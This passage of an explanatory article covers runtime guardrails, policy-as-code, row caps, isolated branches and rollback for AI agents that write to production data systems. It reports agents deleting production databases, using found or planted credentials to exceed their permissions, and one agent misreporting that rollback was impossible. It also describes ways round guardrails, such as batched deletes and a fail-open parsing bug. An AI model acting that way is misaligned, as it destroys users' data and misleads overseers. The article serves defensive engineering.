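# Runtime guardrails and automatic rollback for AI agents on production data systems

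## Agents that change live data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, without a person choosing each step. Some of those tools now write to production data systems, which are the databases, warehouses, lakehouses and pipelines that users and services currently depend on. A mistaken write can destroy or silently corrupt data within seconds. Engineers protect these systems mainly with runtime guardrails and rollback. Runtime guardrails are checks outside the agent that can allow, alter, hold or block its actions as it runs. Rollback returns a system to an earlier recorded state after a bad action has taken effect, and it is automatic when a program starts it without waiting for a person.

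### Live systems and the ways into them

A database holds an application's working records, such as orders, accounts and stock levels, and constantly handles small reads and writes. A warehouse collects data from many databases and arranges it for analysis, so that an analyst can total three years of sales in one query. A lakehouse does similar work but keeps its tables as files in cheap cloud storage, with a separate record of which files make up the current version of each table. Pipelines are chains of programs that connect these systems by copying data from one place, reshaping it and writing it to the next, on a schedule or whenever new data arrives.

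A bad write can affect other connected systems. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends a single request to a web service. The request triggers business logic on the server, which starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes the database.

An agent can access data only through the tools a developer gives it. The program around the model holds a credential, such as a password, key or token, that identifies the caller. In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a database statement, and the program sends it under that credential and returns the result to the model as text. The database engine checks whether the credential permits the statement, but it has no information about the task.

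How much the credential permits is therefore a large part of the story, and the defaults are generous. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran agents against nine database engines, using the login that each vendor's quick-start guide provides. On most engines that login was a superuser, an account with every permission, and some engines asked for no login at all. (The three also develop a database tool, LibreDB Studio.)

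Agents can also bypass the query interface. An agent with a command line can run any program available on the machine and can reach the cloud provider that hosts the database. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to reach the provider: programming libraries, command-line tools, web portals, and infrastructure-as-code, in which an engineer declares the desired set of machines and a tool such as Terraform makes the cloud match it. All four end in calls to the provider's API, and some of those calls can delete the database itself. In February 2026, according to Kaya and colleagues, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date state file and removed the production database along with its automated snapshots. Two months later, an agent at PocketOS deleted a storage volume using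 a token it had found in an unrelated file.

Few organisations restrict agents to a narrow identity. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Of these, 36% said their organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% said they used shared service accounts and 31% said they let agents operate under a human user's identity; respondents could choose more than one answer. An agent using a shared or human account gets all of that account's permissions, and 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Teleport (2026), which sells identity controls for infrastructure, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders and linked excessive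 AI permissions to 4.5 times as many security incidents. This correlation may not be causal, because companies that are careless about permissions may be careless about other things too.

### What can be undone

A transaction is a group of statements that the database engine applies as a whole or not at all. One command can cancel everything in it, but only until the transaction commits. Engines differ in which changes a transaction can undo. PostgreSQL can restore a table dropped inside an open transaction, whereas MySQL commits the transaction as soon as it receives the command to drop a table.

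Recovery from a committed mistake depends on what was saved beforehand, either deliberately or by default. A snapshot is a fixed record of the data at one moment, usually kept by the same system and quick to restore. Apache Cassandra takes one by default before it empties or drops a table, and in Kaya and colleagues' trials, restoring those snapshots undid every such loss, at least when recovery began within seconds. A backup is a separate copy kept for recovery, and it offers the most protection when the credential used to damage the original cannot access it. Restoring last night's backup discards today's orders unless the database engine has logged later changes that an engineer can replay.

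Teams also try to protect live data by testing changes in staging, a copy of the system, before making them in production. Sometimes only a name or a number separates the two. On Valkey, an in-memory store, Kaya and colleagues put production data in database 0, where every connection starts. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials that ended in permanent loss, a command meant to empty staging emptied production instead.

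An action's blast radius is the amount of data and the number of users and systems it can affect. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that it depends on what the agent is able to do, which a warning in the prompt doesn't change. A July 2025 incident at Replit, a platform for building software, fits this argument. An agent deleted a customer's production database during a declared code freeze. It then told the customer that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

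### How an agent differs from a script or an operator

An agent writes each database statement during the task, based on what the previous one returned, so a statement may run without anyone having read it. Scripts also cause accidents on live data, but their commands are written in advance, so a colleague can read them and try them on staging before the first live run.

A human operator also improvises, but slowly, and often stops when a row count is surprising. An agent can send its next statement within seconds, and many live databases would do little to slow it down. Datadog's *State of Postgres* (2026), based on telemetry from its monitoring customers, found that only 15% of production PostgreSQL instances limit how long a statement may run.

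The agent also acts on its interpretation of the task, and everyday requests leave a lot to interpret. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to fix a nightly revenue report that kept failing. The cause was five orders with negative totals, and deleting them was a tempting fix. Another task asked the agent to tidy up production by removing everything except five named tables that the application used. A backup copy of the orders table was not on the list, so the request, taken literally, called for dropping it. Across the experiment's default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss of protected rows, and in 215 of them the only loss was that backup copy.

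An agent that chooses its own steps can also gain permissions during a task that the engineer did not grant it. Kaya and colleagues planted a superuser password in an application table and gave the agents restricted accounts. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had rejected an earlier statement. The models were small enough to run on local hardware, so this low rate should not be used as an estimate for frontier models.

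### What work agents do, and how much they may write

In July 2026, Ang and colleagues described current data agents as largely read-only, meaning that they find records, combine them and return an answer. Their example is a tax agent that estimates last quarter's revenue. If the same agent also corrects the ledgers and files the return, each of those steps changes a record and has legal consequences.

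Agents write data more often in software and operations work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 998,481 tool calls by customers of its Claude models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, while business intelligence, finance and sales each made up a few percent at most. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 919 leaders responsible for agentic AI and found that 72% use agents for IT operations and DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Agents also create most new databases on Neon, a database service owned by Databricks. Their share rose from 0.1% to 80% in two years, according to Databricks usage data reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). New databases don't yet hold live data, so this figure reflects how much agents are used more than the risk they pose.

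Estimates of how many organisations let agents act on production systems vary widely, and most come from vendors. The highest is from Liquibase (2026), which sells software for governing database changes and surveyed 426 people from its own community. It found that 96.5% had some AI interaction with their production databases, but that includes analytics, internal copilots and AI-generated SQL that a person may run. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), 59.5% of 200 senior leaders said their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. Caylent sells cloud services, and every respondent was already engaged with agentic AI. The figure is lower for data work. *AI agents outpace trust in enterprise data, survey finds* (Tarre, 2026) reported that 23.5% of more than 540 data leaders and practitioners had agents in production in data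 and analytics workflows, and another 33.8% had them in pilots. That survey came from The Modern Data Company, a data platform vendor.

Studies of particular deployments found much tighter limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 case studies, found that 68% of deployed agents run fewer than 10 steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of the workflow in advance. In *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), an interview study, four of the twelve companies gave agents bounded tasks such as code review and log analysis, and the output had to pass human review, tests or other guardrails. Nobody at those four companies reported an agent completing a pipeline stage alone. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 published systems that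 use language models to run online services. Fourteen gave advice to a person, six investigated without changing anything, and two could write, both within narrow limits. Published systems probably lag behind what companies do in private, and interviews from 2025 are already old in this field. Still, these studies are more relevant to write access than the vendor surveys, because they examined what a given agent may do, while the vendors mostly asked leaders to judge a whole organisation.

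Organisations commonly seem to give agents some autonomy but keep people involved in riskier work. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), run for the identity vendor Token Security, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had a person review riskier ones, while only 13% reported fully autonomous operation. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, found a similar pattern. Of its survey respondents, 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files, but only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, and 56.1% would never grant root access.

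In Anthropic's data, about 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call separately, often without information about the customer's wider system. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that in a survey by Grant Thornton, which sells audit and advisory services, only one in five organisations had tested a response plan for AI failures.

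None of these figures separately counts the agents that write to live data without review. These agents are probably a minority, but the pilots and the vendors' order books both point to growth.

### One mistake and five views

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has an orders table of 10 million rows. A checkout fault has stored some orders twice, and an engineer tells an agent to delete the 20,000 duplicates. The agent writes a DELETE statement that treats orders by the same customer, on the same day and for the same amount as duplicates. Many customers had bought the same thing twice in a day, so the statement deletes 420,000 rows, of which 400,000 are genuine orders.

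Nothing looks wrong when the agent deletes orders, because the credential permits deletes, the statement is valid, the transaction commits and the engine returns a success message. A scheduled pipeline then rebuilds a revenue table from the remaining orders, and a billing job emails incorrect statements to 5,000 customers. A snapshot can restore the orders, and a second rebuild can correct the revenue table. The emails are an external effect, a consequence outside the system's storage, so a rollback cannot erase them. The shop can only take a compensating action, such as sending a correction.

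Engineers and researchers disagree about how to keep an agent's mistakes from doing lasting damage to live data. Some rely mainly on policy-as-code, fixed rules that a program checks before each action, to block operations such as a delete far larger than the task requires. Others would have the agent work on a branch, an isolated writable copy of the data, and publish the result only after it passes checks. A third group favors gradual release, which applies the change to a small share of the data first and stops automatically if monitored metrics shift too much. A fourth would let the agent change the live table directly and rely on fast, automatic undo. A fifth would require a person or a second model to approve risky statements before they run.

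Most organisations combine several of these controls. Baron asked what safeguards apply to agents' high-impact actions, and 59% named policy restrictions, 53% human approval and 32% runtime checks, so many named more than one. The dispute is over which control to rely on when the others fail.

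## Fixed rules that check each action

A prompt can make a harmful action less likely but, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it cannot stop an action once the agent proposes it. A rule in a separate program can block the action, and it works the same way whether the agent misread the task, followed a malicious instruction hidden in a log file or wrote the wrong statement. This independence from the model is the main reason to rely most on fixed rules. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, takes the idea furthest and requires every control to hold even when an attacker fully controls the agent.

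Rules are also easier to check than a model's judgement. Engineers keep policy-as-code in version control, review each change and run it against test cases before deploying it. If someone disputes a decision months later, an engineer can run the logged request through the same version of the policy and get the same result. There is some evidence that such checks improve policy compliance. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, a system that tests each action against compiled rules, raised compliance across frontier models from 48% to 93%.

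Two common policy languages are Rego and Cedar. Rego belongs to Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that takes a request as structured data and returns a decision. Rego handles arithmetic and nested data, so it suits rules about quantities. Cedar, from Amazon, is narrower. Each statement permits or forbids a type of action by a user on a resource, and a forbid always overrides a permit. These limits make Cedar policies easier to analyse automatically. Shaw (2026) notes in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* that Cedar's developers also test the engine against a formal model by giving both the same random requests.

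### One decision from start to finish

In the duplicate-orders example, the agent's DELETE leaves the model as a tool call, which is a piece of text containing the tool's name and the SQL statement. A gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, receives the call first. The gateway holds the database credential, so the agent has no connection of its own to use instead. It parses the statement and builds a structured request:

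```json
{
  "agent": "orders-maintenance",
  "on_behalf_of": "engineer-17",
  "action": "delete",
  "resource": "orders",
  "environment": "production",
  "estimated_rows": 420000
}
```

The gateway takes the identities from authenticated credentials, the environment from the connection's configuration, and the action from a SQL parser. It should not take any of these fields from the model's description of what it is doing. The gateway needs a parser because a PostgreSQL statement can begin with WITH, end with a SELECT and contain a DELETE in between. A gateway that checked only the first word or the last clause could label that statement a read.

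A policy engine then evaluates the request. In Oathpost, the system that Shaw built and tested, the engine checks every rule and returns pass, fail or not applicable for each, so the log lists all the reasons for a refusal. If the engine allows the request, the gateway forwards the statement to the database. If the engine denies it, the gateway returns the reasons to the agent as text, and the agent can try something else. Many gateways can also escalate, which means holding the call until a person decides.

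Oathpost writes its log entry before it answers. Each entry contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous one, which makes later tampering detectable.

Checking an action takes little time compared with a model call, which often lasts seconds. Shaw measured median decision times of 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds on one laptop, depending on where the check ran. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, measured average times of 5 to 15 microseconds for evaluation alone, with the surrounding systems simulated. Passing messages between programs and writing the log therefore probably took most of the time Shaw measured.

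An operator must also decide what happens when the policy engine doesn't respond. A fail-closed gateway blocks the call, which can turn a fault in the policy service into an outage, while a fail-open gateway lets the call through and raises an alert. Oathpost fails open by default, so a team that writes a strict policy but overlooks this setting has no protection while the engine is down.

### A short policy and the row count it needs

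This Rego policy forbids deletes in production and caps the rows that any statement may affect at 100,000:

```rego
package agent.sql
import rego.v1

default allow := false        # refuse whatever no rule permits

deny contains "no deletes in production" if {
    input.environment == "production"
    input.action == "delete"
}

deny contains "more than 100,000 rows" if {
    input.estimated_rows > 100000
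}

deny contains "row estimate missing" if {
    not is_number(input.estimated_rows)   # the gateway sends 0 for reads
}

allow if {
    input.action in {"select", "insert", "update", "delete"}
    count(deny) == 0          # no deny rule matched
}
```

The agent's DELETE matches two deny rules, because it targets production and would remove 420,000 rows. If someone had mislabelled the connection as staging, the row cap would still block the statement. The policy also blocks TRUNCATE, which empties a whole table, even though no deny rule mentions it, because the allow rule doesn't list it.

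The rule about missing estimates is needed because a comparison with an absent field is undefined in Rego, so a rule that contains one doesn't match. Without the extra rule, a staging delete with no row estimate would get past the cap. Shaw describes a similar gap in Oathpost. When a call has no network destination, the engine marks the rule about permitted destinations as not applicable and allows the call.

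The production ban also blocks the correct delete of 20,000 duplicates. A team that wants an agent to do this job has to write an exception, which leaves the row cap as the only protection. The cap allows the correct delete and blocks the one for 420,000 rows, but it would also allow a delete of 90,000 genuine orders. A cap of 25,000 for this task would be safer, if someone knows roughly how many duplicates to expect.

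The cap also depends on the row estimate. The source that takes the least computation is the database's query planner, the component that chooses how to run a statement. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command returns the planner's estimate without running the statement. The gateway has to read the estimate for the step that finds the rows, because recent versions print zero for the delete itself. The planner works from sampled statistics, which may be out of date, and it usually treats conditions on different columns as independent.

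That assumption can fail badly here. Suppose the DELETE finds duplicates by matching the orders table with itself on customer, day and amount, and that the shop has 2 million customers, 1,000 days of orders and 5,000 distinct amounts. In simplified form, the planner's estimate of matching pairs is:

10,000,000 × 10,000,000 ÷ (2,000,000 × 1,000 × 5,000) = 10

The DELETE would actually remove 420,000 rows, because customers who buy something twice in a day produce matches on all three columns. The rule still allows it, because the estimate of 10 rows is under the cap.

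Running SELECT COUNT(*) with the same conditions as the DELETE gives the exact number of matching rows, but the database has to read the data to count them. The count can still be wrong by the time the DELETE runs, because the checkout keeps adding orders. It also leaves out rows in other tables. If each order has three order lines and the database automatically deletes them along with the order, the DELETE removes another 1.26 million rows.

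The most reliable method is to run the DELETE inside a transaction, check the row count the engine returns, and roll back if it exceeds the cap. Order lines deleted automatically still have to be counted separately. The transaction locks 420,000 orders until it ends, so any customer or service that needs to change one of them has to wait.

### At the gateway, in the database or at the provider

The same rule can often run in more than one place. Where it runs affects what information it can use and what can bypass it.

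| Where the check runs | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Agent, user, task, arguments, earlier calls | Anything that reaches the data by another path |
| Database privileges | Account, table, type of operation | Mistakes within the account's permissions; deletion of the whole database from outside |
| Infrastructure API | Identity, operations on whole databases, disks and snapshots | Every SQL statement |

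The gateway has the most context, but it can only check calls that pass through it. *ActPlane* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a git commit and runs it later. A check on tool calls can miss that commit, so ActPlane enforces rules in the operating system, where the programs that a script starts are also visible. The difficulty is translating a rule such as "run the tests before committing" into a check on low-level system events.

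Database privileges apply to every connection made under the agent's account, including one from a script. They are the usual way to apply least privilege, the principle that each program and user should have only the permissions that the job requires, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). An administrator can give the agent its own account and revoke that account's right to delete from the orders table. But ordinary privileges can't forbid large deletes while permitting small ones. In PostgreSQL, a trigger, which is code that the engine runs when a table changes, can fill part of this gap. It can count the rows that a DELETE removed and raise an error if there are more than 100,000, which makes the engine undo the statement.

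Least privilege is harder to maintain when one agent hands work to another. Tallam's solution is to record the permissions that each party held when it delegated the task, and to allow only what they all have in common:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person who started the task, and Kₙ is the set held by the agent now acting. If an engineer and a planning agent can both delete orders but a summarising agent can only read them, the summarising agent stays limited to reading, even if an attacker hijacks it. In Tallam's implementation, the computed permissions matched this formula for all 5,000 randomly generated chains.

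A rule enforced at the infrastructure API could block any agent identity from deleting a production database or its snapshots. It would have stopped the Terraform command at DataTalks.Club only if the agent was running under its own identity instead of an engineer's.

Podala Narasimha recommends overlapping checks for agents that work on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of machines. In one example, an agent tries to cut a production service to zero running copies. The gateway blocks the call because it can read the argument. If the gateway is misconfigured, or the agent has bypassed it with a stolen token, the Kubernetes API server rejects the same change under its own rule.

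### Cost thresholds

An agent can also do damage by spending too much money. Warehouses often charge for the data a query reads or the time machines run, and an agent that keeps rephrasing a failing query can use a lot of both.

A dry run in Google's BigQuery estimates how many bytes a query would read, without running the query or charging for it. An engineer can also set a byte limit for each query, and BigQuery rejects any query whose estimate exceeds the limit. On tables that BigQuery sorts into blocks, the estimate is an upper bound, so BigQuery sometimes rejects a query that would have stayed under the limit. Amazon's Athena cancels a query once it has scanned more than the permitted amount, and the customer still pays for the data already scanned.

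These limits apply to one query at a time. Suppose the limit is 1 TB, and an agent runs 500 queries that each scan 0.9 TB. Every query passes, but together they scan 450 TB, which costs $2,700 at an assumed price of $6 per terabyte.

Spending monitors track a running total. Snowflake's resource monitors, for example, count the credits that a group of machines has used in a period. When usage reaches a chosen level, they can send a warning, stop the machines after current queries finish, or stop them immediately. Even an immediate stop can take some time, and spending continues until the machines shut down. A monitor may also cover machines that the agent shares with analysts, so an agent's mistake can stop their work too.

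A session budget limits one agent on one task. Podala Narasimha proposes separate budgets for tool calls, changes made within a period, model tokens and money. With a scan budget of 10 TB, the agent in the example could run 11 queries, totaling 9.9 TB, and the gateway would refuse the twelfth. The gateway has to reserve each query's estimated scan size before the query starts. If it only adds up scan sizes afterwards, an agent can launch all 500 queries at once while the total is still zero.

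Cost thresholds do little to protect the orders table, because deleting 420,000 rows is inexpensive. Data quality thresholds would be more relevant, but most of them require the result of the change, so they fit better with checks before publication.

### Answers between yes and no

A rule that can only allow or deny will often block useful work. Tallam's five-plane architecture therefore has six ways to intervene. One plane makes the decision, and the other four carry it out. Those four cover the network, identity, the machine running the agent, and the data. The right-hand column applies each intervention to the shop's DELETE.

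| Intervention | Effect | In the orders example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition resolves | Hold the DELETE while the gateway counts the rows |
| Escalate | Passes the decision to a person or a more authorised agent | Ask the engineer about the 420,000 rows |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Leave it with read access only |
| Modify | Rewrites the action before it runs | Mark the rows as deleted instead of removing them |
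| Defer | Lets the action run only if a condition holds by a deadline | Wait for a new snapshot to finish |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier checkpoint and offsets later effects | Restore the orders and send corrected statements |

Tallam treats allow and deny as special cases of this scheme, with deny as a pause that never ends. The scheme also places checks at seven points in an agent's work, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Agent software always exposes outgoing tool calls, but few products expose the plan, so in practice a team may get only some of the benefit. Tallam has tested the decision logic but not a complete system with a live agent.

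Podala Narasimha uses a simpler scheme for Kubernetes, with seven layers of controls: identity, authorisation, isolation of generated code, network limits, the tool gateway, protection of secrets and runtime detection. Across these layers, the type of action and the environment determine how much an agent can do alone.

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
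| Propose (draft a change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, then a person reviews |
| Act (change something) | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destructive (delete) | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The "propose" row keeps the strict rules workable because an agent that can't delete a production service can still open a pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews and merges and another program applies. The framework comes with example policies but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows agents down. Podala Narasimha accepts that rules can forbid arguments known to be bad but can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

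### Testing a policy before it takes effect

Engineers can test this kind of control on many cases, as Shaw's study of Oathpost shows. Oathpost applies one policy at four places: inside the agent's own program, at a gateway for the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting agents to tools), at a web proxy, and in a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Shaw tested all four with the system's existing test cases and 1,360 generated ones. Whenever a case could be run at the gateway, proxy or hook, the decision there matched the one made inside the agent's program, across 1,865 comparisons per run.

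Five generated test cases exposed a bug that the existing tests had missed. Each contained a whole number with a magnitude of 2⁵³ or more, which the hook could not convert into the format it needed. The hook treated the error as an oversized input and never consulted the policy engine. Under the default fail-open setting, it returned no verdict, so an agent could bypass the policy by adding one very large number to a call. The coding agent's own permission checks then determined whether the call ran. The bug weakens the claim that rules always hold, though it supports the claim that engineers can find and fix faults in them.

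Shaw also deliberately introduced small errors into the code that evaluates policies. Oathpost runs two separately written engines and makes no decision when they disagree. Of the errors that could be loaded, 66% caused a disagreement on at least one case. Another 25% were not detected in any case, although some of them may have had no effect on behaviour.

Test cases can't show how often a new rule will block legitimate work, but an operator can find out by running the policy in observe mode. The engine evaluates and records every real request but always lets the action proceed. The operator then reviews the requests that would have been refused and corrects the rules before enforcing them. Uber did something similar with a model-based filter for customer-facing agents. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a "shadow mode" that monitored production traffic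 without blocking anything, and the team added legitimate requests it had overlooked to the permitted list.

Observe mode is good at finding rules that are too strict but much worse at finding ones that are too loose, because two weeks of normal traffic may not contain a single disastrous delete. A team can test for loose rules by replaying statements from known incidents. It should also confirm that enforcement is on. In Shaw's test policy, the engine fell back to observe mode when a role name was unknown or wrongly capitalised, so it recorded denials but let the calls go ahead.

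### Rules that remember earlier calls

A common objection to fixed rules is that they check each call separately, but the harm may come from a sequence of calls. If the shop's policy permits deletes below the cap, an agent can remove 420,000 orders in five batches of 84,000. An agent that is allowed to read a confidential document may also be allowed to email a summary of it to an outsider.

Policies can handle this if they keep state, meaning a record of what has already happened. The simplest state is a counter. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), lets a policy limit how many times an agent calls a function, and it translates the policy into Rego. For the orders table, the gateway could store the number of rows deleted during the task and include it in each request. The first batch of 84,000 would pass, and the second would bring the total to 168,000 and fail.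 Tallam argues that feeding session history to an engine that evaluates each request separately harms correctness and speed. This seems too strong for a counter, but more plausible for a record of everything the agent has read.

There is also a theoretical limit on what a rule with memory can do. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before a forbidden one, without knowing what it would have done later. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

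- Each run of the program passes or fails by itself, without comparison to other possible runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind, such as "Delete at most 100,000 orders per task", are called safety properties. "The clean-up eventually finishes" isn't a safety property, because an unfinished clean-up might still finish later. "The agent's emails reveal nothing about salaries" isn't one either, because checking it requires knowing whether the emails would have been different if the salaries had been. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress or insert steps, which is close to what Tallam's "modify" does.

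"Never delete a genuine order" is also a safety property, so Schneider's result doesn't rule out enforcing it. In practice, though, the gateway can't reliably identify genuine orders.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, built a more ambitious system at Google. Before an agent starts, a separate language model reads the user's request and the tool documentation, then writes a policy for that task alone. This model never reads the emails or web pages that might contain an attack, unless the user has asked the agent to follow instructions found there. The policy specifies the allowed sequences of calls and can restrict one call's arguments based on an earlier call's results. For example, if a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount from that list.

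The team compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools for each task, assuming that an attacker had already taken over the agent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of attacks and the list blocked 83% to 87%. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, where the attacks used tools the task required, Sapien blocked 65% and the list 32%. Most of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of the content, such as a false statement in a document the agent was supposed to write.

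For the duplicate orders, a policy like this could require a search for duplicates, followed by one delete of at most 20,000 of the orders found. That would stop the bad DELETE. If the engineer hadn't mentioned a number, though, the policy might only require that the deleted orders came from the search. All 420,000 did, so the DELETE would go through.

The extra precision takes time. On Toolathlon, Sapien took an average of 148 seconds per task to write its policy, compared with 28 seconds for the tool list. Whole tasks took 679 seconds with Sapien's policy and 548 seconds with no policy. The deterministic checks took under a millisecond per step, so nearly all the delay came from generating policies and from the model calls that some rules make.

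Sapien also blocked some legitimate work. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy. On Toolathlon, they recovered from 84% of blocked actions within one retry. Blocks were rare on AgentDojo but harder to get around, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. Most of the blocked calls would have made the change the task required, so the agent had no other way to complete it.

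The approach works best with narrow tools. A rule can easily check a payment's recipient and amount, but not what an arbitrary Python program will do. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues switched off the tool that runs Python and restricted the command line, both of which many data engineering agents depend on.

Even a simple counter adds work for the people who run the gateway. If several copies of the gateway share the traffic, they need one up-to-date total, or each copy may allow another 100,000 rows. If the store that holds the total fails, the operator again has to choose between stopping the agent and letting it continue unchecked. Engineers have to test sequences of calls as well as single ones. An agent that opens a new session also gets a fresh allowance, unless the counter is tied to the task or to the person who requested it.

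## Isolated copies and checked publication

A rule that checks a statement before it runs often depends on a prediction, such as the planner's estimate of 10 rows for the DELETE that removed 420,000 orders. If the agent runs the statement on an isolated copy instead, a program can count the missing rows, rebuild the revenue table from the remaining ones and check the total, while customers and services keep using the original. If the result is wrong, the team discards the copy.

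The fullest case for this approach comes from Bauplan Labs, which sells a lakehouse designed for agents. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) argues that infrastructure, not model intelligence, now limits how much data work companies can entrust to agents. Better models still make mistakes, and no list of forbidden actions covers them all, but a platform can keep an agent's work out of production until it passes a set of tests. The paper cites ordinary databases as a precedent. Many users can change a database at once without knowing about each other, because the engine isolates their transactions rather than relying on users to be careful.

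*Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (Sheng, Montana and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bauplan tries to make it impossible to publish a failed run, so that nobody has to find and repair one afterwards.

### Branches made of snapshots

Apache Iceberg, an open format for lakehouse tables, keeps rows in data files that never change once written. Every write to a table creates a new snapshot, which lists the files that make up the table at that moment, and a catalog records which snapshot is current. When an engine deletes rows, it writes new files, and the old ones stay in storage until someone expires the old snapshots.

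*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bauplan extends this from single tables to a whole lakehouse, using ideas from Git, the version-control system for code. A commit records which snapshot every table had at one moment and links to the previous commit. A branch is a named pointer to a commit, and the production branch is called main.

Creating a branch from main copies no data, because it only adds a second pointer to the same commit. If an agent deletes orders on its branch, the platform writes new files, records a new commit and moves the branch's pointer to it. Main still points to the old commit, so anyone who reads main sees all 10 million orders. Engineers call this copy-on-write, because the branch shares every file with the original until a write changes something. A merge switches main to the branch's new snapshots in one step, also without moving data.

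Branches are therefore quick enough to create for every task. In Bauplan's production records, hundreds of thousands of branches were created each week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less.

### Publishing every table or none

Iceberg guarantees that a reader never sees a table halfway through a write. That isn't enough for a pipeline, which usually writes several tables. Suppose the shop's nightly pipeline cleans the orders, calculates revenue from them and then prepares customer statements. Last night's run produced version 1 of each table: O1, R1 and S1. Tonight's run writes O2 and then crashes, which leaves production with O2, R1 and S1.

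Each table is valid by itself, so Iceberg reports no error. But a dashboard that divides revenue by the number of orders now combines the previous night's revenue with tonight's order count. If tonight's cleaning step wrongly removed 420,000 orders, the dashboard shows average order value rising by 4.4%, although customers' spending hasn't changed.

Bauplan's run command prevents this in four steps:

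1. It creates a temporary branch from the target branch, which is usually main.
2. It writes all of the pipeline's tables to the temporary branch.
3. It runs data tests there, including any that the user has written.
4. If neither the code nor the data produced an error, it merges the temporary branch into the target and deletes it.

With this procedure, tonight's crash happens during the second step, and main keeps O1, R1 and S1. The temporary branch stays open so an engineer can query O2 and look for the fault. The agent doesn't have to remember any of this, because the protection is built into the only command it has for running a pipeline. Sheng and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that neither Snowflake nor Databricks, the leading commercial platforms, offered a ready-made equivalent, though Bauplan competes with both.

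The platform also tries to catch errors before the run reaches the test step. Each function in a pipeline declares a schema contract, which lists the columns it expects and returns, with their types. Suppose an amount column changes from whole numbers to decimals. The SQL step that reads it may still work, while a later Python step that expects whole numbers fails. A type checker can flag the mismatch in the editor, and the platform can refuse the plan before it starts any computation. After each function runs, the platform checks the actual data against the contract. An unexpected empty value, for example, stops the run before anything is saved.

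### Agents that repair pipelines

Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, built a prototype in which agents repair a broken two-step pipeline of New York taxi data under these controls. They broke the pipeline by recreating a real incompatibility, in which the release of NumPy 2.0, a numerical library, crashed programs that used version 2.0 of the data library pandas. The agents could read logs, query tables, create branches and run the pipeline on them.

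A separate function called a verifier then took the agent's branch as input and returned true or false, and the branch could merge only if the result was true. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which an untrusted program comes with evidence that the recipient can check. The lakehouse's owner writes the verifier and so doesn't have to trust the agent's account of its work. In the version Tagliabue and colleagues describe, an engineer also confirms the merge.

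Tagliabue and Greco report that success rates varied a lot between models, but don't give the rates. Some models, including GPT-5-mini, failed to repair the pipeline, but none of the failures disrupted production. Tagliabue and Greco call this a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark. It is good evidence that a failed repair can stay isolated, but much weaker evidence about a repair that only looks right, because a package crash is easy to check by seeing whether the pipeline runs. They claim only that agents can publish no more silent errors than people can.

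### Write, audit, publish

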